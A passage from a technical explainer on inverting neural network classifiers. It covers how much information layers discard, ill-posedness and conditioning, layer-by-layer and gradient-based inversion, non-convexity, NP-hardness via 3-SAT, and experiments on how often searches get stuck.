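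Softmax discards one more dimension because adding the same constant to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as 12, 11 and 10.

### How much trained layers retain

These arguments show that layers can lose information, but not how much they lose on ordinary photographs. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* measures this for nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A convolutional layer computes each output from a small patch of its input. For each layer, the researchers fitted a linear formula that reconstructs a patch from the layer's output at that position, then calculated what fraction of the variation between patches the formula recovered in new images.

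In seven of the nine networks, the fraction recovered for layers that read patches larger than a single position fell from nearly 1 at the start of the network to 0.1–0.4 at the end. It fell less in MobileNetV2, from 0.99 to 0.66, and in EfficientNet-B0 it rose again in the last layer, from 0.49 to 0.79. Depth predicted the fraction poorly in some networks. A better predictor was the number of directions that hold 98% of the variation in the patches, divided by the number of output channels. In four ResNet-50 layers with identical dimensions, this ratio was 6.9, 3.5, 6.8 and 7.6, and the fraction recovered was 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38, respectively.

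Replacing a layer's trained weights with random ones, on the same patches, changed the average fraction recovered by only about 0.1 at most, and in 10 of 13 networks the fraction was slightly lower with the trained weights. This suggests that most of the loss comes from passing varied patches through a small number of channels. The figures are lower bounds, since more flexible formulas recovered more from the layers with real bottlenecks. Neighbouring patches also overlap, so a detail missing from one output position may survive in the next. Each figure compares a layer with its own input, so none measures how much of the original photograph reaches the end of the network.

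### Continuous families and separate branches

Non-uniqueness comes in two forms. Lu and colleagues call the inverse problem "locally ill-posed" because the solution is not unique and "globally ill-posed" because there are several solution branches. These descriptions sound alike, but the distinction is clearer in the robotics research they took it from.

In *Learning Global Direct Inverse Kinematics*, DeMers and Kreutz-Delgado wanted to find joint angles that put a robot's hand in a chosen place. An arm with more joints than it needs can move them slightly while the hand stays still, so the solutions form a continuous family. With n joints and m hand coordinates, the family normally has n − m dimensions. This is local ill-posedness, which their next paper, *Global Regularization of Inverse Kinematics for Redundant Manipulators* (DeMers and Kreutz-Delgado, 1992), attributes to "excess degrees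 of freedom". The problem can also be globally ill-posed, because even an arm with no spare joints can reach the same place in several distinct poses. For example, the Puma 560 arm without its wrist has three joints for three coordinates, and four separate families of poses.

The worked example is only locally ill-posed, because its solutions form a single line. If the score were |2x₁ − x₂|, which a network can compute with two ReLU units, the solutions would form two parallel lines, 2x₁ − x₂ = 2.197 and 2x₁ − x₂ = −2.197. A gradient search from (1, 0) would reach the first line, and a search from (0, 1) would reach the second. The problem would then be ill-posed in both senses, which need different remedies. Choosing the point nearest to a reference image leaves one solution on each line, but a separate rule is needed to choose between the lines.

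An image classifier has more input dimensions than output dimensions, so continuous families of images must share the same output, and moving along them is easy. Balasubramanian and colleagues started from a photograph of a goose and moved it in small steps towards a photograph of a Scottish terrier. At each step they removed the component of the movement along the input gradient, so that the classifier's confidence hardly changed, and added a small correction to keep it high. The final image looked like the terrier, but a ResNet-50 classified the image as "goose" with very high confidence at every step. The same procedure worked for every pairing of five images from different classes. Confidence also stayed high along the straight line from each original image to each of its final images.

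It is harder to tell whether a large classifier has separate branches. These paths suggest that the region of high "goose" confidence stays connected over great distances, but the procedure can only find images connected to its starting point, so it could not have found a separate branch. The images also only stayed above a confidence threshold, which is a less strict condition than matching an exact target.

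### When the target changes slightly

Stability, the remaining condition, fails less completely. A class has probability p when its margin, the lead of its score over the other classes combined, is ln(p/(1 − p)). The margin is 4.60 at a probability of 0.99 and 6.91 at 0.999, so raising the target by 0.009 requires increasing the margin by 2.31. The same rise from 0.5 requires an increase of only 0.036. In the worked example, going from 0.99 to 0.999 changes the pixels by 0.92 and −0.46, so one of them moves almost the whole way from black to white.

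Inverting a weight matrix can also magnify errors. A matrix stretches its input by different factors in different perpendicular directions, and these factors are its singular values. Inverting the matrix means dividing by them. If a singular value is 0.01, an error of 0.001 in the output becomes 0.1 in the input. The condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest non-zero one, measures how uneven the stretching is. Pattichis and Pattichis report 7.22 for a one-layer MNIST network and 1.07 for a set of filters in an early layer of ResNet-18, so both are easy to invert in this respect.

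The problem usually gets worse when layers are combined. Behrmann and colleagues calculated the singular values of small networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs. In one network, the largest values grew over the first five layers while the smallest shrank considerably. The sixth layer had a much smaller output and far fewer non-zero singular values, which made its inverse more stable but left more input directions with no effect on the output. They describe this as a trade-off between stability and loss of information. Replacing ReLU with a one-to-one function doesn't avoid this trade-off. Leaky ReLU, for instance, typically multiplies negative numbers by 0.01 instead of setting them to zero, so its inverse multiplies any error in them by 100.

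Magnifying changes in the target by a large but finite factor makes a problem ill-conditioned, not ill-posed. If a linear network has many solutions and a fixed rule picks the one nearest the start, that solution still changes continuously with the target. With a non-linear network, the solution can jump. Suppose a score depends on one pixel and rises in a straight line from 0 to 0.9 as the pixel goes from 0 to 0.2, falls back to 0 at 0.4, and then rises to 1 at 0.8. The darkest pixel value that scores 0.9 is 0.2. For a score of 0.901 it is about 0.76, because the lower peak no longer reaches the target. However small the increase above 0.9, the solution jumps by at least 0.56.

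### Inverting one layer at a time

If we know what information each layer discards, we should be able to undo the layers in reverse order and choose the discarded parts freely. Rossen (1990), in *Closed-Form Inversion of Backpropagation Networks*, proposed this as an alternative to gradient search. His network had one hidden layer and used a sigmoid function with values between −1 and 1. Starting from a target output, he applied the inverse of the sigmoid, then the pseudo-inverse of the weight matrix, and repeated both steps for the layer below. The pseudo-inverse gives the smallest input that produces a required output, which is the one with no null-space part. The same calculation also gives a set of directions that span the null space. Adding any combination of them to the answer gives another exact solution, so a user can look for one that suits the application.

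Rossen noted that the inverse sigmoid does not exist for values outside −1 to 1, and that a small change in the target often leads to such values if a matrix's singular values differ by much more than a factor of ten. His condition for guaranteeing a correct answer is not quite sufficient. It requires at least as many inputs as outputs, and a first weight matrix whose rank is at least that of the second. A network with five inputs, ten hidden units and two outputs can satisfy it, but the first layer can reach only a five-dimensional slice of the ten-dimensional hidden space, and the required hidden values will usually lie outside that slice. The guarantee holds if the rank of the first matrix equals the number of hidden units.

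Pattichis and colleagues extended the idea to deeper classifiers in 2026. Their backward method has five steps.

1. Invert softmax by taking the logarithm of each target probability and subtracting the average of the logarithms.
2. Invert the layer's activation function, and report an error if a value grows too large.
3. Subtract the biases and apply the pseudo-inverse of the weight matrix, after setting very small singular values to zero so that the condition number stays below a limit such as 100.
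4. Add a random vector from the layer's null space, then go back to step 2 for the layer below.
5. Check the finished image's output against the target, as in their Levenberg–Marquardt search.

They applied this to three fully connected networks trained on MNIST, and used the Levenberg–Marquardt search for two vision transformers. For every image they present, the predicted probability reaches 0.9 for the chosen digit and is at most 0.1 for each of the others.

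| Network | Accuracy | Method | Appearance of the images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 linear layer | 91.5% | backward | some resemblance to digits |
| 2 linear layers | 95.4% | backward | random |
| 6 linear layers | 96.9% | backward | random |
| ViT-tiny | 95.7% | Levenberg–Marquardt | random |
| DINOv3-Base | 99.8% | Levenberg–Marquardt | more random than ViT-tiny |

Pattichis and colleagues judged randomness by eye and conclude that it increases dramatically with the complexity of the network. The images fit that description, but the experiment doesn't isolate complexity as the cause. The backward method adds noise at each layer with a null space, so a deeper network can receive more of it, and the transformer searches started from random images. The one-layer network also differs because, without the added noise, its solution is a weighted sum of ten weight patterns, one for each digit, and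 these patterns often look a little like digits.

The result also depends on where the search starts. In the 2024 paper, Pattichis and Pattichis inverted one-layer and five-layer networks of the same type by starting from training images or their averages, and the results looked like digits. An image that looks like a digit is no more correct as an answer to the inverse problem than one that doesn't, since both come from the same vast set of solutions.

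### Does the backward method find every solution?

Pattichis and colleagues say that their backward method generates "all possible input images" that give the chosen probabilities. For a target made of scores, this holds if every activation function is one-to-one and every layer can produce any output vector, because each solution then corresponds to exactly one choice of null-space vector at each layer. The dimensions also agree. The five-layer network from 2024 took 784 pixels and had layers of 256, 256, 128, 32 and 10 units. If its matrices have full rank, their null spaces have 528, 0, 128, 96 and 22 dimensions, which add up to 774, or 784 − 10.

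The claim is false for a target made of probabilities. The probabilities have only nine free values, so the preimage has 775 dimensions. The method misses one of them because softmax discards any constant added to all the scores, and Step 1 always chooses the scores whose average is zero. It therefore never produces an image whose scores are all higher by 1, even though that image has the same probabilities.

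This choice can also make the method fail when a solution exists. The three networks used SELU, an activation function whose output never goes below about −1.76, after every linear layer, including the last. Consider a three-class target with probabilities of about 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007. Step 1 turns them into scores of 3, −1 and −2, but SELU cannot produce −2. Scores of 13, 9 and 8 give the same probabilities, and SELU can produce all three. In deeper layers, a random null-space vector can also push a value below −1.76, and the method must then discard that attempt.

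Setting small singular values to zero makes the inverse stable, but the result no longer reproduces the part of the output that depended on those values, so the image may not produce the target output. The check in step 5 detects such images but does not repair them. The published procedure also has no step that keeps pixels within their valid range.

Even where the argument holds, a finite number of random draws cannot cover a space of several hundred dimensions. The experiments used null-space noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which keeps most samples close to the pseudo-inverse solution. The method also doesn't apply to ReLU or max-pooling, which most convolutional classifiers use. Pattichis and colleagues are working on a version for ReLU networks that uses linear programming, which can handle the inequalities that inactive units produce.

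## Why the loss is non-convex, and how hard exact inversion is

In the worked example without pixel limits, a gradient search on the cross-entropy reaches a probability of 0.9 from any starting image, provided the steps are small enough. It cannot get trapped because the loss is convex. A function L is convex if, for any two inputs a and b and any number θ between 0 and 1,

L(θa + (1 − θ)b) ≤ θL(a) + (1 − θ)L(b).

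The graph of a convex loss never rises above the straight line joining any two of its points. Suppose a search stops at an image a, but another image b has a lower loss. The line from L(a) to L(b) slopes downwards, and the loss can't rise above it, so the loss falls as soon as the search moves towards b. This means a is not a local minimum, so every local minimum of a convex loss is a global one.

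### Linear classifiers

For a linear classifier with a softmax output, the cross-entropy for target probabilities tₖ is

L(x) = ln Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) − Σₖ tₖsₖ.

Along any straight line through input space, each score sⱼ changes at a constant rate rⱼ. The second derivative of the loss along that line is

Σⱼ pⱼrⱼ² − (Σⱼ pⱼrⱼ)²,

which is the variance of the rates when rate rⱼ has probability pⱼ. A variance is never negative, so the loss never curves downwards.

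However, a variance can be zero. In the worked example, moving along (1, 2) changes neither class's score, so the loss is flat in that direction. *Inverse classification with logistic and softmax classifiers* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, 2026) therefore adds a penalty, (λ/2)‖x − x̄‖², where x̄ is the image the search starts from. The penalty curves upwards in every direction, so the loss plus the penalty has exactly one minimum.

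They found this minimum with Newton's method, which uses second derivatives to choose each step. This normally requires solving a system with one equation per input value, but for a softmax classifier they reduced it to one equation per class. On four datasets with up to 131,072 input values, the method converged in about 10 steps and took 1 to 100 milliseconds. Convexity rules out suboptimal local minima, but gradient descent was still far slower and sometimes reached the limit of 1,000 steps. In two of the datasets, the inputs were features that a deep network computed from photographs, so turning the answer into a picture would mean inverting that network as well.

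Even with a linear classifier, the choice of loss can make the problem non-convex. The derivative of a convex function of one variable never falls as the variable increases. The derivative of the squared error on the probability falls from −0.00004 at a score of −10 to −0.0059 at a score of −5, so this loss is non-convex. In the two-class case it still has no false minimum, because its derivative is zero only at the target.

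Adding the distance penalty can create one. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada warn against maximising the probability itself with such a penalty, because the result seems to have a useless local minimum very close to the starting image. A classifier with one input and p = σ(x) shows how this happens. Let the search start at x̄ = −10 with λ = 0.01, so that it minimises

0.005(x + 10)² − σ(x).

The loss is lowest at x = 1.84, where the probability is 0.86. But it has another minimum at −9.995, where the probability is 0.00005, and the search stops there almost immediately. The probability is so flat near −10 that even a weak penalty outweighs its slope. Replacing −σ(x) with −ln σ(x) leaves a single minimum, at x = 1.99, with a probability of 0.88.

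### What a hidden layer changes

Cross-entropy is convex here only because the scores are linear in the pixels. With the score |2x₁ − x₂|, which takes two ReLU units to compute, it is non-convex. For a target probability of 0.9, the solutions form two parallel lines, and the cross-entropy is 0.325 on both. Halfway between them the score is 0, the probability is 0.5 and the cross-entropy is 0.693, whereas a convex loss could be at most 0.325 there. A search that starts exactly halfway, for example at (0, 0), may never move, because both hidden units receive an input of zero, where most software sets the derivative of the ReLU to 0.

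Within one linear region of a ReLU network, the scores are linear in the input, as they are for a linear classifier. Cheon (2020), in *An Outer-approximation Guided Optimization Approach for Constrained Neural Network Inverse Problems*, proves that any loss that is convex in the outputs is also convex in the inputs within such a region. The whole problem therefore consists of convex problems, one for each pattern of active and inactive units. It is hard because there can be so many patterns. A layer of 100 units with 784 input pixels can produce all 2¹⁰⁰ of them, about 10³⁰, if its weight vectors are linearly independent and the pixel values are unbounded.

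Cheon also shows that a point is a local minimum, where a search can end, exactly when no point in any region touching it has a lower loss. The minimum may lie inside a region, where the gradient is zero, or on a boundary, where the loss rises on both sides although neither side's gradient is zero. A search can also end in a region where the loss is completely flat.

### A network with two bumps

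A network with a single pixel is enough to show these cases. Let the pixel value x range from 0 to 5, and let the output f(x) consist of two triangular bumps. One has a height of 0.6 and its peak at x = 1, and the other has a height of 1 and its peak at x = 4. Each extends 1 to either side of its peak, and the output is zero elsewhere. Six ReLU units produce this function. Writing R(z) for max(0, z),

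f(x) = 0.6R(x) − 1.2R(x − 1) + 0.6R(x − 2) + R(x − 3) − 2R(x − 4) + R(x − 5).

The target is 1 and the loss is (f(x) − 1)², so the only solution is x = 4. The gradient of the loss is 2(f(x) − 1) times the slope of f. The table shows three searches with a step size of 0.1.

| Start | Output | Slope of f | Gradient of the loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.84 | stops at x = 1 with a loss of 0.16 |
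| 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | never moves; the loss stays at 1 |
| 3.2 | 0.2 | 1 | −1.6 | approaches x = 4, where the loss is 0 |

The search from 0.5 climbs the lower bump. The gradient is −0.48 just left of the peak and +0.48 just right of it, so the search moves back and forth across x = 1 until the step size shrinks. The search from 2.5 is on a plateau between the bumps, where the gradient is zero. The search from 3.2 cuts its distance to the solution by a fifth at each step and is within 0.01 of it after 20 steps. The search succeeds only from starting points between 3 and 5, which make up two-fifths of the range.

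A different loss wouldn't remove the local minimum at x = 1. The output itself peaks there, so any loss that grows as the output falls further below the target has a minimum at the same place. This includes cross-entropy, although it does help with saturation.

Changing the target can remove the trap at x = 1. A target of 0.5 has four solutions, at about x = 0.83, 1.17, 3.5 and 4.5. The lower bump now reaches the target, so the search from x = 0.5 finds the solution at 0.83. The search from x = 2.5 still does not move. With a target of 0.8, the trap at x = 1 returns, with a loss of 0.04.

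A one-pixel example may overstate how common traps are in larger images. With a single score as the target, the input gradient of the squared error is a multiple of the score's gradient. A search whose score is too low can therefore stop only where the score's gradient is zero, such as on a plateau or at a peak. In one dimension, a peak blocks the only route to a higher one. With 784 pixels, a point is a peak only if the score falls in every direction, and the search may be able to go around a ridge in the loss. With several outputs, the search can also stop where the changes that would correct one output make another worse by the same amount.

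### Non-convex is not the same as ill-posed

A problem can have one solution or many, whether or not its loss is convex, and all four combinations occur in very small examples.

| | One solution | Several solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Convex loss | 2x = 1 | 2x₁ − x₂ = 2.197 |
| Non-convex loss | x³ = 1 | two bumps with a target of 0.5 |

The equation x³ = 1 is well-posed in Hadamard's sense, because every target has exactly one cube root, which changes continuously with the target. Yet the loss (x³ − 1)² curves downwards between 0 and about 0.74, and its derivative, 6x²(x³ − 1), is zero at x = 0 as well as at the solution. The point x = 0 isn't a local minimum, because the loss keeps falling to the right of it, but it still stops many searches. A search that starts at x = −1 with a step size of 0.01 has only reached about −0.016 after 1,000 steps. It never gets past 0, because the gradient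 shrinks faster than the remaining distance. With a step size of 0.1, the first step happens to jump from −1 to 0.2, and the search then finds the solution.

Ill-posedness and non-convexity are independent, with one exception. A convex loss can have a line of solutions but not two separate branches, because its minima form a convex set, which contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. A problem that is globally ill-posed, in the sense DeMers and Kreutz-Delgado used for robot arms, therefore always has a non-convex loss.

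The remedies differ too. For a linear classifier, a small distance penalty makes the solution unique and, if the loss is cross-entropy, creates no traps. In the two-bump example with a target of 1, the solution is already unique, and the same penalty would not remove the trap.

### From linear programming to NP-completeness

Since gradient search can fail, one might look for a method that always finds a solution when one exists. *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time* (Lei, Jalal and colleagues, 2019) studies this question for generators, networks that turn a short list of numbers, called a code, into an image. Inverting a generator means finding the code for a given image. The paper's results on exact inversion concern ReLU networks in general.

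A single layer is easy to invert. Its active units give linear equations and its inactive units give linear inequalities, so finding an input that satisfies them all is a linear program. Standard algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time (the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size). The solutions form a convex set.

With two layers, they need not. Lei and colleagues give the example

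G(z) = R(R(z₁ + 2z₂) − R(3z₁ + z₂)).

Both (−1, 1) and (1, 3) have an output of 1, but their midpoint, (0, 2), has an output of 2. The preimage of 1 consists of two half-lines that meet at a right angle at (−0.2, 0.6). It is connected, so a preimage can be non-convex without having separate branches.

For deeper networks, Lei and colleagues prove that deciding whether any input produces a given output is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but a method that always found one in polynomial time could be used to solve every problem with quickly checkable solutions in polynomial time. Most researchers believe that no such method exists. The proof shows that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, can be rewritten as a problem of inverting a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or not-B or C", and the task is to choose true or false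 for each variable so that every clause holds.

The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and −1 for false. Each clause has one hidden unit. For "A or not-B or C", its value is

R(−a + b − c − 2).

If the clause fails, then a = −1, b = 1 and c = −1, and the unit's value is 1. If the clause holds, at least one part of it is true, so the sum is negative and the unit's value is 0. One output adds up these units, so it is 0 exactly when every clause holds.

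Real-valued inputs could avoid the difficulty by taking values such as 0, which represent neither true nor false. Two extra layers therefore clip every input to the range from −1 to 1, and a second output adds up their absolute values. With n variables, this output equals n only if every clipped value is 1 or −1. Some input produces the target (0, n) exactly when the formula can be satisfied.

Inverting these networks is as hard as 3-SAT even if a small error is allowed. Suppose each of the two outputs is within 0.2 of its target. Every clipped value must then have an absolute value of at least 0.8. An unsatisfied clause would have a unit value of at least 3 × 0.8 − 2 = 0.4, which is too large for an output that must be below 0.2. Rounding the clipped values to 1 or −1 therefore gives an assignment that satisfies the formula.

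*MixCon* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves a related result for two-layer networks in which each output stays small. No polynomial-time algorithm can always keep the root-mean-square error per output below a certain constant, unless fast randomised algorithms exist for every problem in NP. The constant is below two billionths in the paper's argument, so the result doesn't rule out a method that gets within 0.01 of each output.

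Small networks can still be inverted exactly. Cheon describes how to give each ReLU unit a binary variable that records whether it is active, which turns the network into a mixed-integer program. A solver can then find a solution or, unlike gradient search, prove that none exists. In the worst case, though, the number of activation patterns it must examine grows exponentially with the number of units.

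### Exponential lower bounds and their assumptions

NP-completeness doesn't determine how long inversion must take. Duman Keles and Hegde (2023), in *On the Fine-Grained Hardness of Inverting Generative Models*, derived specific bounds from two widely used assumptions. The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) states that there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables. The strong version (SETH) states that, as the number of parts k in each clause grows, no algorithm can do substantially better than trying all 2ⁿ assignments.

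Assuming SETH, they proved that no algorithm can decide exact inversion for every four-layer ReLU network with n inputs in 2 to the power (1 − ε)n steps, for any ε > 0. Assuming ETH, they proved a somewhat weaker exponential bound for approximate inversion when the error is measured by Euclidean distance.

Both assumptions are false. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof found by an AI model and formalised in the proof-checking language Lean. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n, which refutes ETH. SETH implies ETH, so SETH is also false, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported a simpler refutation.

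The theorems of Duman Keles and Hegde remain valid as conditional statements, but they no longer give a lower bound. The same applies to an exponential bound that Li and colleagues derived from ETH, though not to their main result. NP-completeness also holds, because the new algorithms take more than polynomial time.

None of this makes inversion faster in practice. The lower bounds came from translating formulas into networks, so a faster method for formulas doesn't automatically give a faster one for arbitrary networks. The new algorithms are also impractical. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's best version does the same work as exhaustive search unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

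### Random networks that expand

Some networks are easy to invert. Lei and colleagues prove that a ReLU network of any depth can almost always be inverted in polynomial time if its weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution and each layer has at least 2.1 times as many outputs as inputs. Each output is positive with probability one half, and each positive output gives a linear equation in the layer's inputs. A layer therefore gives at least 1.05 equations per input on average, which is enough to determine the inputs. With 20 inputs and 100 outputs, for example, about 50 outputs are positive and any 20 of them suffice. Solving the last layer's equations gives the exact output of the layer before it, and the method repeats this layer by layer until it recovers the code.

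In *Invertibility of Convolutional Generative Networks from Partial Measurements*, Ma, Ayaz and Karaman proved a guarantee for gradient descent on two-layer convolutional generators with random weights and sufficiently large expansion. The loss is non-convex, but it almost always has a downhill direction except close to the correct code and close to one negative multiple of it. In their experiments, gradient descent never ended at the negative multiple.

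Gradient descent can need more expansion than layer-by-layer inversion does. Lei and colleagues tested both methods on random networks with 250 hidden units and 600 outputs, and varied the number of inputs. With few inputs, both methods always recovered the code. With 60 or more, gradient descent always failed, while the layer-by-layer method always succeeded up to 109 inputs. The outputs still determined the code in that range, so the failures came from the search and not from missing information.

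The evidence from trained generators is mixed. Ma and colleagues report that gradient descent also worked on generators trained on real data. Lei and colleagues trained a small generator of handwritten digits, with 20 inputs, 60 hidden units and 784 outputs, and found that gradient descent almost never reached the global minimum. They attribute this to local minima, but they used a small step size and stopped after at most 10,000 steps, so some of the searches may have been unfinished.

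These guarantees don't apply to classifiers, which contract. A digit classifier might turn 784 pixels into 256 hidden values and then into 10 scores. The layer-by-layer method would begin with 10 equations for 256 unknown hidden values, which infinitely many hidden vectors satisfy. It may return one that the first layer can't produce, as Rossen's method can. This doesn't happen in a random expanding network, because each layer's equations have only one solution.

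The guarantees are also for recovering the one correct input, which isn't possible with a classifier because a vast number of inputs are solutions. The search only has to find one of them. This could make it easier than inverting a generator, but the theorems for random generators don't cover that case.

The proofs also assume that the network's weights are random. Ma and colleagues defend this assumption by showing that the weights of trained networks, including the classifier ResNet, roughly follow a normal distribution. But shuffling the weights within each layer would leave that distribution unchanged and almost certainly ruin the classifier. What a network has learned depends on how its weights are arranged, which the proofs treat as random.

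The hardness result, by contrast, covers networks shaped like classifiers, because the network that encodes a 3-SAT formula can have thousands of inputs but has only two outputs.

### Worst cases and typical searches

An NP-completeness proof shows that inversion is hard for some networks and targets, on the usual assumption that P and NP differ, but it doesn't show how common they are. The hard networks have weights chosen to encode a difficult formula, and there is no reason to expect training on photographs to produce such weights. Deciding whether a network can produce an arbitrary output can be hard, but someone who inverts a classifier usually wants a high score for one class, and training has already ensured that many images have one.

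The difficulty of a problem also doesn't determine whether gradient descent gets stuck. For example, when the 3-SAT network encodes the single clause "A or B or C", its target is (0, 3) and seven of the eight possible assignments are correct. Suppose the search minimises the squared error from (−0.9, −0.9, −0.9), close to the one wrong assignment. The clause unit is 0.7, above its target of 0, which pushes the inputs towards zero. The other output is 2.7, below its target of 3, which pushes them back towards −1. The search settles at about (−0.83, −0.83, −0.83), where the two effects cancel and the loss is 0.5. A solution needs at least one positive input, but the clause unit switches off before any input reaches zero, leaving only the push towards −1.

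The same happens with any formula. If the steps are small and no input starts at zero, the search never changes the sign of an input, so it succeeds only if the starting signs already satisfy the formula. If 10 clauses share no variables, a random start satisfies all of them with probability (7/8)¹⁰, or about 26%. With 100 such clauses, the search would succeed about once in 630,000 attempts, although a person could solve the formula by hand, making one part of each clause true.

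## How often real searches get stuck

A search can fail by stopping short of the target, as two of the three searches did in the two-bump example, or by reaching it with an image in which a person recognises nothing. The loss shows whether a search stopped short, but someone has to look at the image to tell whether it is recognisable.

Higher activation does not guarantee a clearer image. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) describes repeated searches for images that activate a face-responsive region in a model that predicts brain responses. The runs varied more in how recognisable their images were than in activation, and the clearest face did not have the highest activation.

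To find out how often searches stop short, researchers usually repeat a search from many starting images and compare where the runs end.

### Nine random starts

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues made an early test of this kind in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009). They trained a deep belief network and a stacked denoising autoencoder, each with three hidden layers, on 2.5 million distorted MNIST digits, and another such pair on 100,000 patches of 12 × 12 pixels from nature photographs. These networks learn without labels and have no class scores, so the searches maximised the activation of single hidden units.

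Erhan and colleagues ran nine searches per unit, each starting from random pixel values between 0 and 1 and continuing until the activation had almost stopped rising. After every step, they rescaled the image so that its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values, equalled the dataset average. Most of the searches led to roughly the same pattern, and the final activations were close together. This surprised them, because the activation of a third-layer unit is a highly non-convex function of the pixels. They wrote that either they had been "consistently lucky" or these functions tend to have a single main peak.

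The published evidence for this is thin. The paper shows the results of different starts for only four units per dataset and gives no activation values. Nine matching results could also all be the same local maximum. The fixed norm also makes agreement more likely. If a unit is linear in the pixels, its activation has exactly one local maximum among images of a given norm, so units that behave almost linearly would produce the same agreement.

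On slightly harder data, patches of 20 × 20 pixels, the searches no longer converged to a single solution. Erhan and colleagues attributed this to the complexity of the pictures. The number of pixels can't be the reason, because each patch has 400 and an MNIST digit has 784.

The thesis *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) reports that six runs from the same noise image, with the same settings and random seed, produced similar but not identical images of each class. Such differences are not failures if every run reaches a high score.

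### Restarts near a real image

Much larger restart experiments come from research on adversarial examples. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used five images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10. They defined a small box around each image by limiting how far any pixel could change, then started 100,000 searches from random points in it. Each search adjusted the pixels to make the cross-entropy for the correct class as high as possible within the box.

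For each image and network, the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers, but the final images were about as far apart as random points in the box. On the straight line between two of these images, the loss dipped in the middle. The box therefore contained many separate local maxima of similar height, and it hardly mattered which one a search found.

This result doesn't extend to searches from noise. The box contains only slight variations of one photograph, and any wrong class counts as a success, whereas a search from noise has to find one particular class in the whole input space. The experiment also had no target value, so its clustered losses don't show that searches would reach one. For example, 100,000 searches for a target prediction could all fail by stopping at the same loss above zero.

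Even near real images, a single search can miss solutions. Mądry and colleagues also trained an MNIST network to resist small changes, and it classified 98.8% of unaltered test digits correctly. Accuracy fell to 91.8% when they ran one 100-step search per digit, and to 89.3% when they ran 20. One search found about three-quarters of the errors that 20 searches found. Restarts also help with newer architectures. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), three random starts per image raised the search's success rate on vision transformers and on CLIP, a network trained to match images with text.

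### Searches from noise on ImageNet classifiers

Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, searched from random noise for images that GoogLeNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, would label "golf ball". Using different penalties and image transformations, they produced one image that partly resembled golf balls and another that contained only fine patterns or noise. The cross-entropy was practically zero for both.

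The loss rose to a high barrier on the straight line between these two images. They started a new search from the image at the top of the barrier, moving only at right angles to the line. It found an image with almost no loss, and the straight lines from there to both golf-ball images also had almost no loss. The loss is therefore non-convex, but the two very different solutions belong to one connected region of low loss. For two photographs of jackfruit, the largest pixel change needed to get off the barrier was 1–5% of the image's largest pixel value. They could connect every pair they tested, though some pairs needed several rounds.

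As with the goose and terrier images, the paths only had to stay above a confidence threshold, here a probability of about 0.999. The paper also doesn't report how many searches from noise failed, so the experiment gives no success rate.

Training seems to matter. The same kind of search failed on an untrained GoogLeNet, and Vrabel and colleagues think the high input dimension is probably the reason. But the trained GoogLeNet has the same number of inputs, so dimension alone can't explain the failure. The search did succeed on an untrained ResNet18 with 32 × 32 images.

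Success rates for gradient searches from noise on recent classifiers are hard to find, and the closest recent figures come from a search that uses no gradients. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) started from a black image, repeatedly set one randomly chosen colour value to a random number, and kept each change only if the probability of the target class rose. They tried 50,000 such changes for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

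| Classifier | Classes reached | Median probability | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 89.1% | 96.9% | 75.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 96.0% | 98.0% | 79.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | 100% | 99.6% | 99.4% |

A class seems to count as reached when it becomes the top prediction, even if its probability is low. In one shorter run of another method, 65% of AlexNet's classes counted as reached, although the median probability was 26%. The median and mean differ in the first two rows because a minority of classes stayed far below the rest.

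The searches for these classes may have run out of attempts before getting stuck. An image of this size has 150,528 colour values, so 50,000 attempts are too few to try even one change to each. An evolutionary search, which keeps and mutates many candidate images, reached 99.1% of AlexNet's classes with the same number of attempts per class, so suitable images existed for nearly all of them.

Because the method accepts only improvements, each successful search follows a path from a black image to the target class along which the probability never falls. A gradient search follows a different path and might still get stuck. But each backward pass computes how all 150,528 input values affect the output, so there is little reason to expect a gradient search to do worse. Black worked best as a starting image and random pixels worst, so searches that start from noise may do worse.

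If a search can reach a high probability, it can also reach a lower one. The network's output changes continuously with the pixels, so a search that goes from a probability of 0.001 to 0.99 must pass through an image with a probability of exactly 0.9, though that image may lie between two steps. The same argument works for a single score, but not for a complete vector of outputs, because the path can pass through the right value of each output at a different image.

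### Making the surface easier to descend

If the loss surface obstructs the search, one option is to search in different coordinates. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Landscape Learning for Neural Network Inversion*, train a second network for this purpose. The network they want to invert, F, stays fixed. The second network, θ, turns a new variable z into an input x = θ(z), and the gradient search adjusts z instead of x. For a desired output y, training minimises the average over many examples of

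Σₜ L(F(θ(zₜ)), y), where z₀ = 0 and zₜ = zₜ₋₁ − η ∂L/∂zₜ₋₁.

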